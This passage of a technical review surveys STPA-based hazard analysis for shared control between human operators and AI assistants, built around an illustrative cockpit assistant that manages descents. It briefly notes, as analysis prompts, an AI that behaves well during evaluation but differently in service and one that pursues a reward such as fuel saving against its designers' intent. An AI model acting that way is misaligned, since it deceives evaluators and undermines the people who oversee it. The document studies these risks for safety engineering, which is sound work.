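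In the illustrative cockpit, the pilot might miss the crossing point because the map is zoomed in too far (information), or see it and judge that there is time to finish a checklist (decision). The pilot might also dial in the lower altitude, forget to press the knob that starts the descent, and believe the aircraft is descending (action). This slip has no obvious place in France's three parts, because the pilot's beliefs and choice of action were right until the pilot let go of the knob without pressing it. It would fit in Montes's fifth part, the execution of the action.

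The review covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Because this finding comes from mapping published work onto the ships' control loops, it indicates where analysts expect trouble, not how often operators cause it at sea. The review also describes two kinds of shore-based operator. One evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, while the other waits for the system to request a takeover. "The operator does not take over" is an unsafe action for both, but the analyst should look for its causes in different places. For the first operator, the analysis should start with the decision. For the second, it should start with whether the system made the request and whether the operator noticed it.

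In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues study ships that an operator controls from a remote centre while some seafarers remain on board. They argue that STPA finds problems in the operator's tasks but has limited ability to identify their cognitive and organisational causes. They therefore use STPA to find the hazards, the unsafe control actions and their causal scenarios, then extend the scenarios with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS).

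HFACS sorts causes into four levels. A pilot who misjudges the distance to the crossing point commits an unsafe act. Fatigue would be a precondition for that act. If a manager rostered the pilot for a third night flight in a row, that is unsafe supervision, and if the airline has too few pilots to do otherwise, that is an organisational influence. The scheme is useful because an analyst who has filled in only the lowest level can see that the three above it are empty. The study lists decision errors, unsafe supervision and organisational problems among the factors that earlier work on ships often overlooked, and it recommends better technology and targeted training for operators.

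The complaint about STPA is fair for the plain method but less so once an analyst adds France's questions or Harrington's templates, which cover much of the same material. HFACS describes human error more than it explains it, a weakness the ship study acknowledges when it reviews an earlier combination of the two approaches for railways. An analyst who only labels the pilot's waiting a "decision error" has not learned why waiting seemed sensible. HFACS probably works best after somebody has traced the beliefs, as a check on whether the analysis has reached the supervisors and the organisation.

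### What the assistant learned

Now suppose the assistant is responsible for the descent and has received the air traffic control instruction that the pilot entered, but it does not start the descent. A conventional list of software causes would include a faulty sensor, a coding mistake and a missing requirement, but a component that learned its behaviour from data can fail without any of these.

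*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines the process model of an AI controller as its understanding of the process from training and later fine-tuning. Engineers can look up the process model of an ordinary brake controller, but an AI controller's is not written down, so the analyst has to infer it from the controller's training and behaviour.

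An analyst can begin by checking how well the training data fit the situation. Suppose that the developers trained the illustrative assistant on recorded flights, and that in nearly all of them the aircraft left its cruising level to land. The assistant could have learned to time a descent mainly by the distance to the destination, and would then treat a descent halfway through the flight, to make way for traffic, as not yet due. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of cause as distribution shift, in which conditions in service differ from those in training, the AI performs poorly, and monitoring does not detect the change.

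An assistant that misjudges its confidence can then fail to ask for help when it should. Suppose the illustrative assistant has to consult the pilot whenever its confidence falls below 90 per cent. It reports 95 per cent confidence both on ordinary flights, where it is right 95 times in 100, and on the rare descents for traffic, where it is right only 60 times in 100. It consults the pilot in neither case, so errors rise from 5 to 40 in 100. Because the unfamiliar situation causes both the errors and the failure to ask for help, an analyst would be wrong to treat the 90 per cent rule as an independent backup. A test on ordinary flights would not reveal this mistake.

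The assistant may also have a wrong estimate of the pilot's state. Suppose the designers want the assistant to announce each descent before starting it, and to hold back announcements while the pilot is overloaded. The pilot has just hurried back from the galley and has a fast pulse. The sensor measures the pulse correctly, but the assistant wrongly infers overload and delays the announcement, which delays the descent. A fault list that covers only the sensor would miss this error, because it is in the inference. The analyst should trace every decision that uses the estimate, including those that appear to concern only the aircraft.

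An update to the assistant can introduce a cause that was absent when the analysts finished. Suppose the developers retrain the assistant, and the new version gets more descents right but reports higher confidence on all of them. Some cases that used to go to the pilot now exceed the 90 per cent threshold, which engineers chose for the old version, so they no longer reach the pilot. Barrett and colleagues list changes through model updates and through learning in service among the things that a human controller may fail to understand about an AI.

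Their prompts also cover an AI that ranks its goals differently from what the designers intended. For example, aircraft generally burn less fuel at high altitude, so an assistant trained with a strong reward for saving fuel might keep the aircraft high for as long as its forecast allows. Any error in the forecast would then make the descent late.

These prompts need some adaptation before an analyst can use them for a cockpit assistant. Barrett and colleagues consider a human who controls a process that contains an AI. They leave out automated AI controllers and AI that augments a human controller, and say that their work has not yet fully addressed hybrid human-AI controllers. The cockpit in the example contains an AI controller and, when the pilot and the assistant both hold the descent, something close to a hybrid.

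Prompts about the AI itself, such as those on distribution shift, updates and goals, carry over easily because they apply wherever the AI is in the diagram. Prompts about a human who over- or underestimates the AI's capabilities belong with the pilot's beliefs. The prompts also cover an AI that behaves well during evaluation but differently in service. This is hard to imagine in a small network that only times descents, but it belongs on the list if the assistant runs on a general-purpose model. There is little evidence for the prompts so far. Barrett and colleagues tried them on one hypothetical system, an agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, and found them straightforward to use.

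### Following the cause back into development

Most analysts have not traced these causes to their source. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. In 29 of them, the control loops covered only the system in operation, while the other two included its development. All 31 treated the learned component as a single box.

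Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension that addresses both gaps. It divides the learned model into its layers, so an analyst can ask, for example, whether an early layer has lost the distinction between a descent to land and a descent for traffic. This seems feasible for a network with a few layers whose functions engineers understand, but much less so for a very large model. DeepSTPA also adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. When Qi and colleagues compared the methods on an automatic emergency braking system, they focused on how much more of the control structure DeepSTPA models, reasoning that more control actions can lead to more unsafe actions and causes. A larger diagram will nearly always produce a longer list of causes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the additional ones matter.

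The development loops are still worth drawing for the illustrative assistant, because the trace then continues to the developers, who are controllers in those loops. Their control action is to approve the training data, and their feedback is the assistant's score on test flights. If they took the test flights from the same recordings as the training flights, almost none would include a descent for traffic, and the score would be high. The developers would approve the data because that score led them to believe the assistant could handle descents. The analyst can then put France's questions to them as well, starting with what could have shown them that the recordings contained so few of these descents.

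## Tracing causes between operator and assistant

In the cockpit example, the pilot asks the assistant to take over the descent. The assistant has lost its traffic data and refuses, but the refusal appears on the screen while the pilot is studying a chart. The pilot still believes the assistant has taken over, while the assistant's record lists the pilot as responsible for the descent. The aircraft flies past the crossing point at its old level. An analyst who examined only the pilot or only the assistant would find little to correct, because the pilot had asked for help and the assistant had refused a task it could not perform.

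Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) lists coordination and communication among controllers as a separate class of accident causes. The other classes are the controller's own operation, the actuators and controlled processes, and the surroundings.

### Who each controller thinks has the descent

One of the design rules for the illustrative cockpit prevents the pilot and the assistant from both holding the descent. Each can therefore have one of two beliefs about it, "I have it" or "the other has it". Together they make four pairs:

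| Pilot's belief | Assistant's record | Result (illustrative) | Feedback that would expose the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot has it | The pilot has it | Agreement | |
| The assistant has it | The assistant has it | Agreement | |
| The assistant has it | The pilot has it | Gap: neither starts the descent | An alarm when the descent is nearly due and nobody has prepared it |
| The pilot has it | The assistant has it | Overlap: both may start the descent | A notice to each, before any command takes effect, that the other is about to descend |

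A gap, where neither agent commands the descent, is harder to notice than an overlap, where both do. An overlap becomes visible by the time the second command arrives. With a gap, the aircraft flies exactly as it would if the two agreed until the descent is due. Feedback about a gap therefore has to be triggered by the absence of a command, which requires a deadline and a clock.

A pilot can use a display of the assistant's record of who is responsible for the descent to correct a false belief, but the display gives the assistant no information about what the pilot believes. The assistant needs input from the pilot for that, such as a button press or a spoken read-back.

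The autopilot may have its own setting for whose commands it accepts. The pilot, the assistant and the autopilot then each have a record of who controls the descent. With two possible values each, the records can combine in eight ways, and all three agree in only two of them. If the pilot and the assistant agree that the pilot has the descent, but the autopilot still accepts only the assistant's commands, the pilot's command has no effect. The autopilot should therefore report a rejected command to whoever sent it.

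Messages between the operator and the assistant can also get lost. Adding a confirmation doesn't solve this, because the last message in any exchange is always unconfirmed. Designers can choose which mismatch a lost message causes. In the illustrative cockpit, a lost offer creates a gap if the assistant has already given up the descent task, and a lost acceptance creates an overlap if the assistant still has the task. The overlap is probably the better choice here, as long as the autopilot rejects a duplicate descent command.

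A message can arrive intact and still be misunderstood. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) model transfers between people and machines and ask whether an AI can interpret a person's intent. For instance, the pilot in the example might say "I'll look at the descent in a minute", meaning to check the assistant's plan, and the assistant might record that the pilot has taken back control of the descent.

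Conflicts over control authority can also arise between two people. Munekata (2022), in *Safety in US Air Force Tandem Seat Pilot Training Applying STAMP Processes*, applied STPA to a hypothetical training aircraft and focused on such conflicts between the instructor and the student. The instructor has to be able to take over at any moment, so a designer can't remove the overlap in authority simply by giving only one of them the controls.

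### From an unsafe combination to its causes

STPA-Teaming's procedure for tracing such causes starts with an unsafe combination of control actions found in the previous step of the analysis. Kopeikin and colleagues first consider what reasoning by the controllers could have produced it, then identify the internal factors behind that reasoning. Next they look for collaborative factors, using the nine dynamics as prompts, and finally for causes in the rest of the control loop.

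In one illustrative gap, neither controller starts a descent that is due. Each might fail to act for one of three reasons: it has the wrong information about when the descent is due, it treats the other controller as holding the task, or it has both facts right and still does not act. Pairing the operator's three possible reasons with the assistant's gives nine combinations.

Some of these pairs require two unrelated errors at the same time. The analyst should look most closely at pairs that a single event could cause. For example, the pilot might mishear the crossing point on the radio and enter the wrong one. Both controllers would then wait too long, and the assistant could not catch the mistake because its only information about the crossing point came from the pilot.

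For the refusal that the pilot missed, the four steps might give these results:

| Step | Result (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Possible reasoning | The pilot waits for the assistant, and the assistant's record shows that the pilot has the descent |
| Internal factors | The pilot assumes that a request succeeds unless something indicates otherwise. The assistant treats a refusal as complete once it has sent the message |
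| Collaborative factors | Transfer of authority: nothing requires the pilot to acknowledge a refusal. Cognitive alignment: the two never compare their records of who has the descent |
| Other factors | The screen shows the refusal for only five seconds, in a corner that the chart can cover |

An analyst who considered only the internal factors might recommend training pilots to watch for refusals, and one who considered only the screen might recommend making the message larger. Either change would help, but the pilot and the assistant could still disagree after some other missed message. Regularly comparing their records would catch the disagreement whatever its cause.

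Kopeikin and colleagues also link the resulting scenarios to the design decisions about each dynamic. If the designers later change how the assistant hands over the descent, they can look up the scenarios that depend on the transfer of authority. But the prompts do not guarantee that the analyst finds the right factor. Neogi and colleagues describe the current methods for finding new causal scenarios as heuristics.

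### STPA-Coordination

An older extension starts from the relationship between the controllers. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Kip Johnson (2017) argues that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety results partly from their coordination, and that hazard analysis gave little guidance on examining it. His STPA-Coordination adds steps for working out how flawed coordination could lead to unsafe control, guided by four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs. Johnson also adapted STAMP's accident investigation method and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident with a Patriot missile in Iraq.

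The nine elements include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding, according to Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. An analyst of the illustrative cockpit could use these five as follows:

| Element | How coordination could fail (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Authority | The pilot takes the assistant's "descend now" as advice, but the designers meant it as an instruction |
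| Communication | The assistant announces the descent while air traffic control is speaking, and the pilot hears neither properly |
| Feedback | The pilot changes the planned descent, and nothing shows whether the assistant has adopted the change |
| Predictability | The pilot does not know whether the assistant will cancel the descent if the aircraft turns |
| Common understanding | The pilot plans to arrive early, while the assistant plans to save fuel |

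The last two failures can happen even if every message gets through. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) stresses that coordination is not the same as communication. A pilot who has heard "descending in two minutes" still needs to know what would change the assistant's plan.

Coordination can also be missing or come too late to help. In the example cockpit, the assistant might plan a descent without consulting the pilot about the route, or consult the pilot only after the descent has begun. The analyst should distinguish these cases, because a missing consultation calls for a new link, while a late one calls for a deadline on an existing link.

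The 2024 work used a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, and recorded the analysis in SysML, a standard modelling language for systems engineers. Building the model took 54 hours, and the later steps demanded more creativity and knowledge of the system. The team then turned to human-autonomy teams more generally in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025; *Safety Science*, January 2026 volume). Stensrud and colleagues credit this line of work, which includes air combat scenarios, with showing that the method can model complex interactions between human and AI agents.

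In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) analysed one vertical relationship, between a higher and a lower level of control, in an autonomous space system and derived 139 design constraints. Some of them may overlap or matter little, but a team analysing every relationship in a cockpit will probably spend a lot of time sorting the results.

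### Choosing between the two extensions

STPA-Teaming works backwards from a dangerous combination of actions, and STPA-Coordination works forwards from a relationship that could go wrong. Starting from a combination gives the analyst a definite event to explain, but limits the search to the actions the analyst has listed. An analyst who starts from a relationship can find problems that nobody has yet tied to a particular action, such as two controllers with different priorities, but still has to show that these problems lead to a hazard.

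STPA-Teaming is probably the better choice when several controllers can act on the same process, especially if functions pass between them. This applies to the pilot and the assistant, and to the aircraft in Bishop's study, which have to maintain a laser link together. STPA-Coordination suits decision-makers who control different things but depend on one another's decisions. Pennington and colleagues present it as a method for systems made up of other systems, such as a fighter and its uncrewed wingman.

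In the example cockpit, the pilot and the assistant share control of the descent, so STPA-Teaming fits them. Air traffic control never operates the aircraft's controls, but its instructions and the crew's plans have to match, so STPA-Coordination is the more natural choice for that link. Applying both extensions to every pair would duplicate effort, because both deal with authority and shared understanding.

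### The Valkyrie drone crews

The most detailed account of STPA-Coordination with real operators comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's Valkyrie programme, in which small crews control groups of drones. Crew members alternate between the roles of mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches the scene, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. The drones can also fly autonomously, and a fallback module makes decisions if, for example, the radio link fails.

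Stensrud and colleagues studied a five-day certification course that consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators managed up to three drones at a time. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. The results focus on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the crew completed the other under low cloud with poor visibility.

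Operators followed the syllabus and the guidelines in both sessions, but coordination still failed at times. When they switched roles, they were sometimes unsure whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" worked, but they could overwhelm an operator who was watching several drones, who then missed cues or responded late. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were uncertain which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue with its task.

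The analysis sorted these problems by element of coordination. It placed the confusion over orders under authority, the alerts under communication and feedback, and the uncertainty about the drones under predictability and common understanding. The researchers proposed an interface that shows the status of each task and who has command authority in each role. They also called for filtering and prioritising alerts, training scenarios with an adversary that changes its behaviour, and stronger fail-safe modules.

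They also drew the work as a network, with functions such as "battery management" as nodes and flows of information and commands as links. This is useful when roles change. If the pilot and assistant in the example swapped two functions, the links to those functions would stay the same, and the analyst could check whether each warning now reaches the function's new holder.

The study shows that coordination can fail even when operators follow their instructions and the automation works as designed. Its evidence for the remedies is weaker. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the constraints and training directly made authority clearer, but they report no before-and-after measurements. The proposals are also broad, and "clarify command authority" would need much more detail before anyone could test it. The role switches they describe took place between two people, and the paper lists real-time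 reassignment of tasks in mixed teams as a gap for future research.

### Authority in one place, responsibility in another

The operator and the assistant may agree on who has a function and still disagree about who should check it. The cause may be the mismatch between authority and responsibility that Neogi and colleagues describe. In the illustrative example, this mismatch leaves the pilot to monitor a descent that the assistant may start.

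Operators under pressure can easily neglect monitoring, because delaying other tasks usually has immediate consequences, while a missed check has none as long as everything is going well. In the illustrative cockpit, the pilot might skip the check on a hundred flights, see the assistant descend correctly each time, and then not be watching on the next flight, when it fails to descend. A loss scenario that included only the pilot's inattention as a cause would be incomplete, because the allocation created a duty that the pilot could neglect without noticing any effect.

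Crew resource management, the established practice for working together in a cockpit, gives airline crews some protection against this because it explicitly requires monitoring. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation might need something similar. They also point out that the 1951 Fitts report described humans as poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. A pilot who has to compare the aircraft's height with the clearance at a set point may therefore do better than one who is told to watch the assistant.

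The pilot also needs the right information and a sensible standard for monitoring. In the drone-delivery simulation described earlier, the measured accuracy of monitoring also depended on whether the standard was an operational objective or an idealised model of the process. For the descent, the objective is to leave the level before the crossing point. If the pilot instead compared each step with the assistant's ideal plan, harmless deviations would look like faults.

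Sometimes the responsible person can do nothing useful. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an electric aircraft with eight rotors whose control system suffers a catastrophic fault. Making the pilot responsible in such a case does not give the aircraft a backup, because it is unclear whether a pilot could recover it.

Alerts that designers may hope will reduce the need for monitoring can introduce another cause of hazards, which arises from how the operator and assistant interact. Neogi and colleagues describe a project led by Collins Aerospace in which a software agent learned a pilot's preferences for warnings about position errors during landing. The agent trained on scripted pilot responses, and its rules settled after about 35 of 50 trials. In service, such an agent might learn from a busy pilot who dismisses warnings without reading them. It would then warn less often, and the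 pilot might take the silence to mean that all was well. The project's researchers proved that one system with a learned warning threshold still met its requirements. An analyst relying on such a proof would need to make sure that the requirements included a limit on this drift.

### Pairing the two decision loops

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from the messages that pass between the human and the machine. It models each party as a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting, and the two loops may run at very different speeds. The approach builds on paired diagrams that LaMonica and colleagues introduced in 2022, and adds a procedure for finding failures and tracing their effects.

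The analyst diagrams the activities of both parties and marks each point where one passes something to the other. For each of these interactions, the analyst uses a general list of failures as prompts, adapting them to the system, and then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One set of prompts concerns the user's intent, meaning whether the person is using the output as the designer intended, misusing it, abusing it or ignoring it. The other covers the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's output. Variability means that the same input can produce different outputs, whereas poor stability means that a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

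Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring forward the landing of an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The human observes the machine's decision as a recommendation, which might change too often or take too long to understand. Repeatedly receiving incomprehensible recommendations could lead the controller to either of two opposite errors, ignoring them all or following them without understanding them.

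The prompt about stability helps identify a problem in the illustrative cockpit. If the assistant recommends a descent whenever the predicted distance to other traffic falls below 5 miles, a forecast that wavers between 4.9 and 5.1 miles will make the recommendation appear and disappear. It may disappear while the pilot is acting on it. A simple remedy is to withdraw the recommendation only when the predicted distance exceeds 6 miles. An analyst using STPA-Teaming could find the same problem, but the method's nine dynamics do not mention unstable output.

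Larwood and colleagues intend the method for early design work, alongside conventional safety and human-factors analysis. In their example the human always makes the final decision, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a function that passes between human and assistant. The analyst takes the list of interactions from the diagram, so the list can also omit a message that should exist but doesn't. For instance, the illustrative pilot's radio calls never reach the assistant, so the analyst would have no interaction to examine. An analyst who wants to use the paired loops should therefore look for missing links in the general control structure first.

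## Turning scenarios into requirements and a choice of allocation

Engineers must turn each loss scenario into a requirement they can implement and test. Poh's method assigns control to people and machines last, so the requirement at first specifies only what the system must achieve. This suits a system with changing roles, because a requirement such as "the assistant must start the descent" is wrong whenever the pilot is controlling the descent.

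### Two requirements for the cockpit

Suppose that a software rule in the illustrative cockpit returns the descent to the pilot 30 seconds before the aircraft has to leave its level. The pilot is on the radio and reads the message after 20 seconds, then needs 10 seconds to work out the situation and 3 to act. The descent starts 3 seconds late. The neutral requirement is that the descent must not change hands so late that the new holder cannot start it in time. The designers then settle who may start a handover, and when:

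> Illustrative requirement 1: In the last 60 seconds before a descent is due, neither the assistant nor a software rule may start a handover of the descent unless the assistant can no longer perform it. In that case the assistant must offer it to the pilot at once.

The limit of 60 seconds leaves 27 seconds to spare in this scenario. Without the exception, the descent would stay with an assistant that had lost its traffic data. But the exception allows the late handover again, so it needs its own requirement, such as the time budget's 6-second limit on alerts.

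The pilot may still start a handover in the last minute, and the assistant may refuse it. That was the scenario in which the refusal vanished from the screen while the pilot studied a chart. Together with the detour that the pilot agrees to by radio, it leads to a requirement on what each party must know:

> Illustrative requirement 2: The pilot's display must show who holds the descent according to the assistant's record, and must keep a refusal visible until the pilot acknowledges it. Before it starts a descent, the assistant must receive any route the pilot has agreed to.

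Poh's procedure for finding such information needs begins by sorting the requirements into control requirements, which describe decisions that somebody has to make, and constraint requirements, which limit how they may make them. One control requirement and its constraints together form a responsibility. The analyst then lists what the holder of that responsibility has to know, what actions it needs, and what feedback would keep its knowledge up to date. In Poh's air traffic example, the responsibility is to keep aircraft from colliding. Its holder has to know the planned trajectories, any operational constraints, and whether each aircraft has received its new instructions, so it needs feedback on all three.

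The feedback must come from whoever already has the information. In the example cockpit, only the pilot and air traffic control know about a detour agreed by radio. The designers can require the pilot to enter the detour before the assistant may start a descent, or have air traffic control send it to the aircraft as data. Requirement 2 allows either, but the first gives the pilot more work at a busy moment.

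A single scenario can also lead to more than one requirement. In *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), air traffic management receives feedback about a possible collision but is too busy with other conflicts to deal with it. One requirement is that air traffic management must resolve every conflict it identifies. Another is that it must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage. This second requirement addresses the reason for the lapse. The cockpit equivalent would be a limit on how much work the pilot may hold at once.

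### Comparing ways to divide the work

Once the responsibilities are clear, the designers can consider how to allocate them. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) use STPA to derive the control responsibilities needed to fly an advanced rotorcraft concept safely. They then compare the safety and human factors benefits and trade-offs of different ways to allocate those responsibilities to the pilot or the automation, which helps the designers select an architecture. Unlike Fitts's list, which starts from what people and machines are generally good at, this approach starts from what could go wrong in a particular aircraft.

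Poh's air traffic study is an example of such a comparison. The analyst applies STPA to each option, merges the scenarios into one list and marks the options in which each scenario occurs. Scenarios that occur in only some options become criteria for choosing between them, while those that occur in every option still need requirements but don't affect the choice. Poh considered whether a central manager should prevent conflicts or each aircraft should prevent its own, and left the other four responsibilities with air traffic management. The criteria were how well the controllers make decisions when several conflicts occur at once, how quickly they respond in crowded airspace, and how vulnerable their course changes are to communication errors.

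The same method might give this result for the illustrative cockpit:

| Scenario (illustrative) | Pilot holds both functions | Pilot holds route, assistant holds descent | Assistant holds both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder of the descent is busy on the radio and starts it late | Yes | No | No |
| The holder of the descent does not know of a detour agreed by radio | No | Yes | Yes |
| The two holders plan a route and a descent that do not fit together | No | Yes | No |
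| The holder of the descent learned from flights with few mid-flight descents | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot mishears where the descent has to begin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because functions can move between the pilot and the assistant in this cockpit, the designers don't have to choose one column. They can use the differences between the columns to write rules for the allocator. A busy pilot seems to be a reason to give the descent to the assistant, and a new detour seems to be a reason to leave it with the pilot. But a radio call about a detour creates both conditions at once, so the two rules conflict. No choice of allocation solves this, so the assistant needs the route information that requirement 2 calls for.

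The divided option has the most scenarios, but a count would be a poor way to choose, since one scenario could matter more than all the others. The third row supports the earlier rule against giving the assistant control of the descent while the pilot alone controls the route. Poh cites a similar case from Leveson's work on a mobile robot with an arm and stabiliser legs. With separate controllers, the legs could retract before the arm was stowed, and the robot could tip over. Giving one controller both jobs made them easier to coordinate.

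Criteria can also conflict. Friesen argues in *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters* that automation which mainly informs pilots and leaves the decisions to them increases their workload but makes pilot and aircraft together more resilient to unexpected events. A designer who wants both low workload and high resilience has to judge how much of one to give up for the other, because a table of scenarios doesn't determine that choice.

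The evidence that this kind of comparison improves on earlier work is encouraging but limited. Poh found 19 benefits and trade-offs in the air traffic study, compared with 9 in the existing literature. The largest difference was in feedback and other inputs, where Poh found five and the literature had none. However, Poh both developed the method and made the comparison, which drew on only two earlier publications. A longer list of criteria is also not evidence that designers who use it will choose a safer system.

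Each additional option needs its own analysis, which limits how many designs a team can consider. *STPA enabled safety assessment in the architecting of complex systems* describes how software can generate control structures and detailed control loops from a model of the architecture. On a wheel brake system, this took much less time and effort than drawing them by hand.

### Deciding what to analyse first

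A hazard analysis can quickly produce hundreds of causes and requirements. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies 317 unsafe control actions for flights by electric vertical-takeoff aircraft between London Heliport and Silverstone. The analysts ranked these and traced the causes of only the top 110, which still produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking again, they had 124 requirements. Experts judged that existing rules and procedures did not cover 56 of these.

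The ranking of unsafe actions combined the severity of the possible loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy, and an expert score. The experts considered disruption, criticality, ease of detection, effect on others, and likelihood. For the requirements, they also considered time and cost. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, likewise suggests in its STPA guide using risk priority numbers to identify the most critical results.

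Ranking let the team give regulators a usable list. However, the team did not analyze the causes of the other 207 unsafe actions, and the experts had to score likelihood before anyone had traced the causes. In the illustrative cockpit, an expert who had not yet seen how "the pilot does not acknowledge a refusal" leads to a missed descent could easily give it a low score. Elizebeth and colleagues say the ranking is meant to set the order of work without overlooking requirements, but that holds only if someone later analyzes the rest of the list.

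### Ranking causes by their influence on each other

Analysts can also rank causes by how they affect one another. *Causal factor analysis of AI-based avionics system based on improved STPA-DEMATEL* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a virtual assistant for an airliner with a single pilot. STPA supplies the causal factors, including weaknesses in the assistant's AI. Experts then judge how strongly each factor influences the others, and DEMATEL (Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory) combines their judgements.

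In the standard version, experts rate each direct influence from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong). These invented ratings cover three factors from the illustrative cockpit, with the influencing factor on the left:

| Illustrative direct influence | On the training data | On the assistant's confidence | On the pilot's checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contain few mid-flight descents | 0 | 3 | 1 |
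| The assistant is overconfident | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The pilot stops checking descents | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The 2 in the last row is based on the assumption that the assistant adjusts its confidence when the pilot corrects it. If the pilot stops checking, the assistant gets no corrections and stays overconfident.

The analyst divides every rating by the largest row total, here 4, to get a matrix D. The first row becomes 0, 0.75 and 0.25. D contains only direct influences, but the training data also affect the pilot indirectly, through the assistant's confidence. D² gives the influences that take two steps, D³ those that take three, and so on. Adding them all gives the total influence:

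T = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A factor's row total in T shows how much influence it exerts, and its column total shows how much it receives. The sum of the two is the factor's centrality, and the row total minus the column total is its cause score.

| Factor (illustrative) | Row of T | Exerted | Received | Centrality | Cause score |
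|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0, 1.75, 2 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Assistant's confidence | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 6.75 | −0.75 |
| Pilot's checking | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |

The pilot's checking is the most central factor, but it is mostly an effect of the other two. A team that ranked factors by centrality might start with pilot training, while one that ranked them by cause score would start with the assistant's training data. Starting with the data looks better here, because better data would also reduce the overconfidence that leads the pilot to stop checking.

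The result depends heavily on single judgements. If the experts changed the 2 in the last row to 0, the cause score for the assistant's confidence would rise from −0.75 to 0.25, and the confidence would be classed as a cause instead of an effect. Liu and colleagues try to handle uncertain judgements with a form of fuzzy logic that lets an expert express partial support, partial opposition and some hesitation. They conclude that their version overcomes the vagueness of expert ratings. It may well handle hesitation and disagreement better than whole numbers do, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

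### Estimating human error

STPA-CREAM also attaches a probability to each human error. It combines STPA with the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. In *Risk identification and safety assessment of human-computer interaction in integrated avionics*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) use it to study how two pilots set up a head-up display for an approach. The display projects flight data into the pilot's forward view.

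The analysis divides the task into 11 activities, such as entering the runway and confirming it, and classifies each as observation, interpretation, planning or execution. Each type of error has a basic probability, such as 0.03 for a missed action or 0.07 for a missed observation, which the analyst multiplies by weights for nine working conditions. When the conditions score 40, the probability of failing to enter the runway is 0.0432, which is 0.03 multiplied by 1.2 twice. When they score 90, it is about 0.0018. The analyst's judgement of working conditions can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

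The method also uses UPPAAL, a model checker, which searches the possible behaviours of a formal model for ones that break a rule. One unsafe action is that the pilot decides to use the display when it is not working normally. The analysis found three kinds of path to this decision: the pilots operate the equipment wrongly, enter or confirm the settings wrongly, or do both. The search is useful even to a team that distrusts the probabilities, because it can find sequences that nobody thought to write down. It covers only the behaviour in the model, so it misses anything a pilot might do that the modeller left out.

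Combining the probabilities takes more care than calculating them, because the errors may not be independent. When conditions score 60, one pilot forgets the runway entry with probability 0.036, and the other misses the item to be confirmed with probability 0.084. If the errors were independent, both would happen about 3 times in 1,000. But a single radio call could distract both pilots. If the second pilot missed half of the entries the first forgot, both errors would happen 18 times in 1,000, six times as often.

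A Bayesian network can represent such a common cause. Some of the same researchers published a combination of STPA and a Bayesian model for head-up displays in 2020. The network can also use different probabilities for each phase of a mission. Suppose the illustrative pilot misses 40 per cent of handover messages while on the radio and 2 per cent otherwise. If the radio is busy 10 per cent of the time in cruise and 50 per cent during the approach, the pilot misses 5.8 per cent of messages in cruise and 21 per cent during the approach. This would be a good reason for stricter handover rules during the approach, if somebody had measured the 40 per cent rather than guessed it.

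### The dispute over probabilities

Safety engineers have long written requirements as probabilities. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* gives an example that limits unintended braking of all wheels late in the takeoff run to fewer than 5 times in a billion flights. STPA produces constraints without such numbers, which its developers regard as a strength.

A presentation from AVIATE (2024), a research centre at the University of Illinois, argues against probabilistic risk assessment, the usual way of calculating such figures. The method assumes that components fail independently, and it does not work for accidents in which no component fails. The presentation also rules it out for software, new designs and human error in complex systems. In two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, results varied by three to four orders of magnitude, so an event rated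 at once in a thousand flights in one assessment could be rated at once in a million or more in another.

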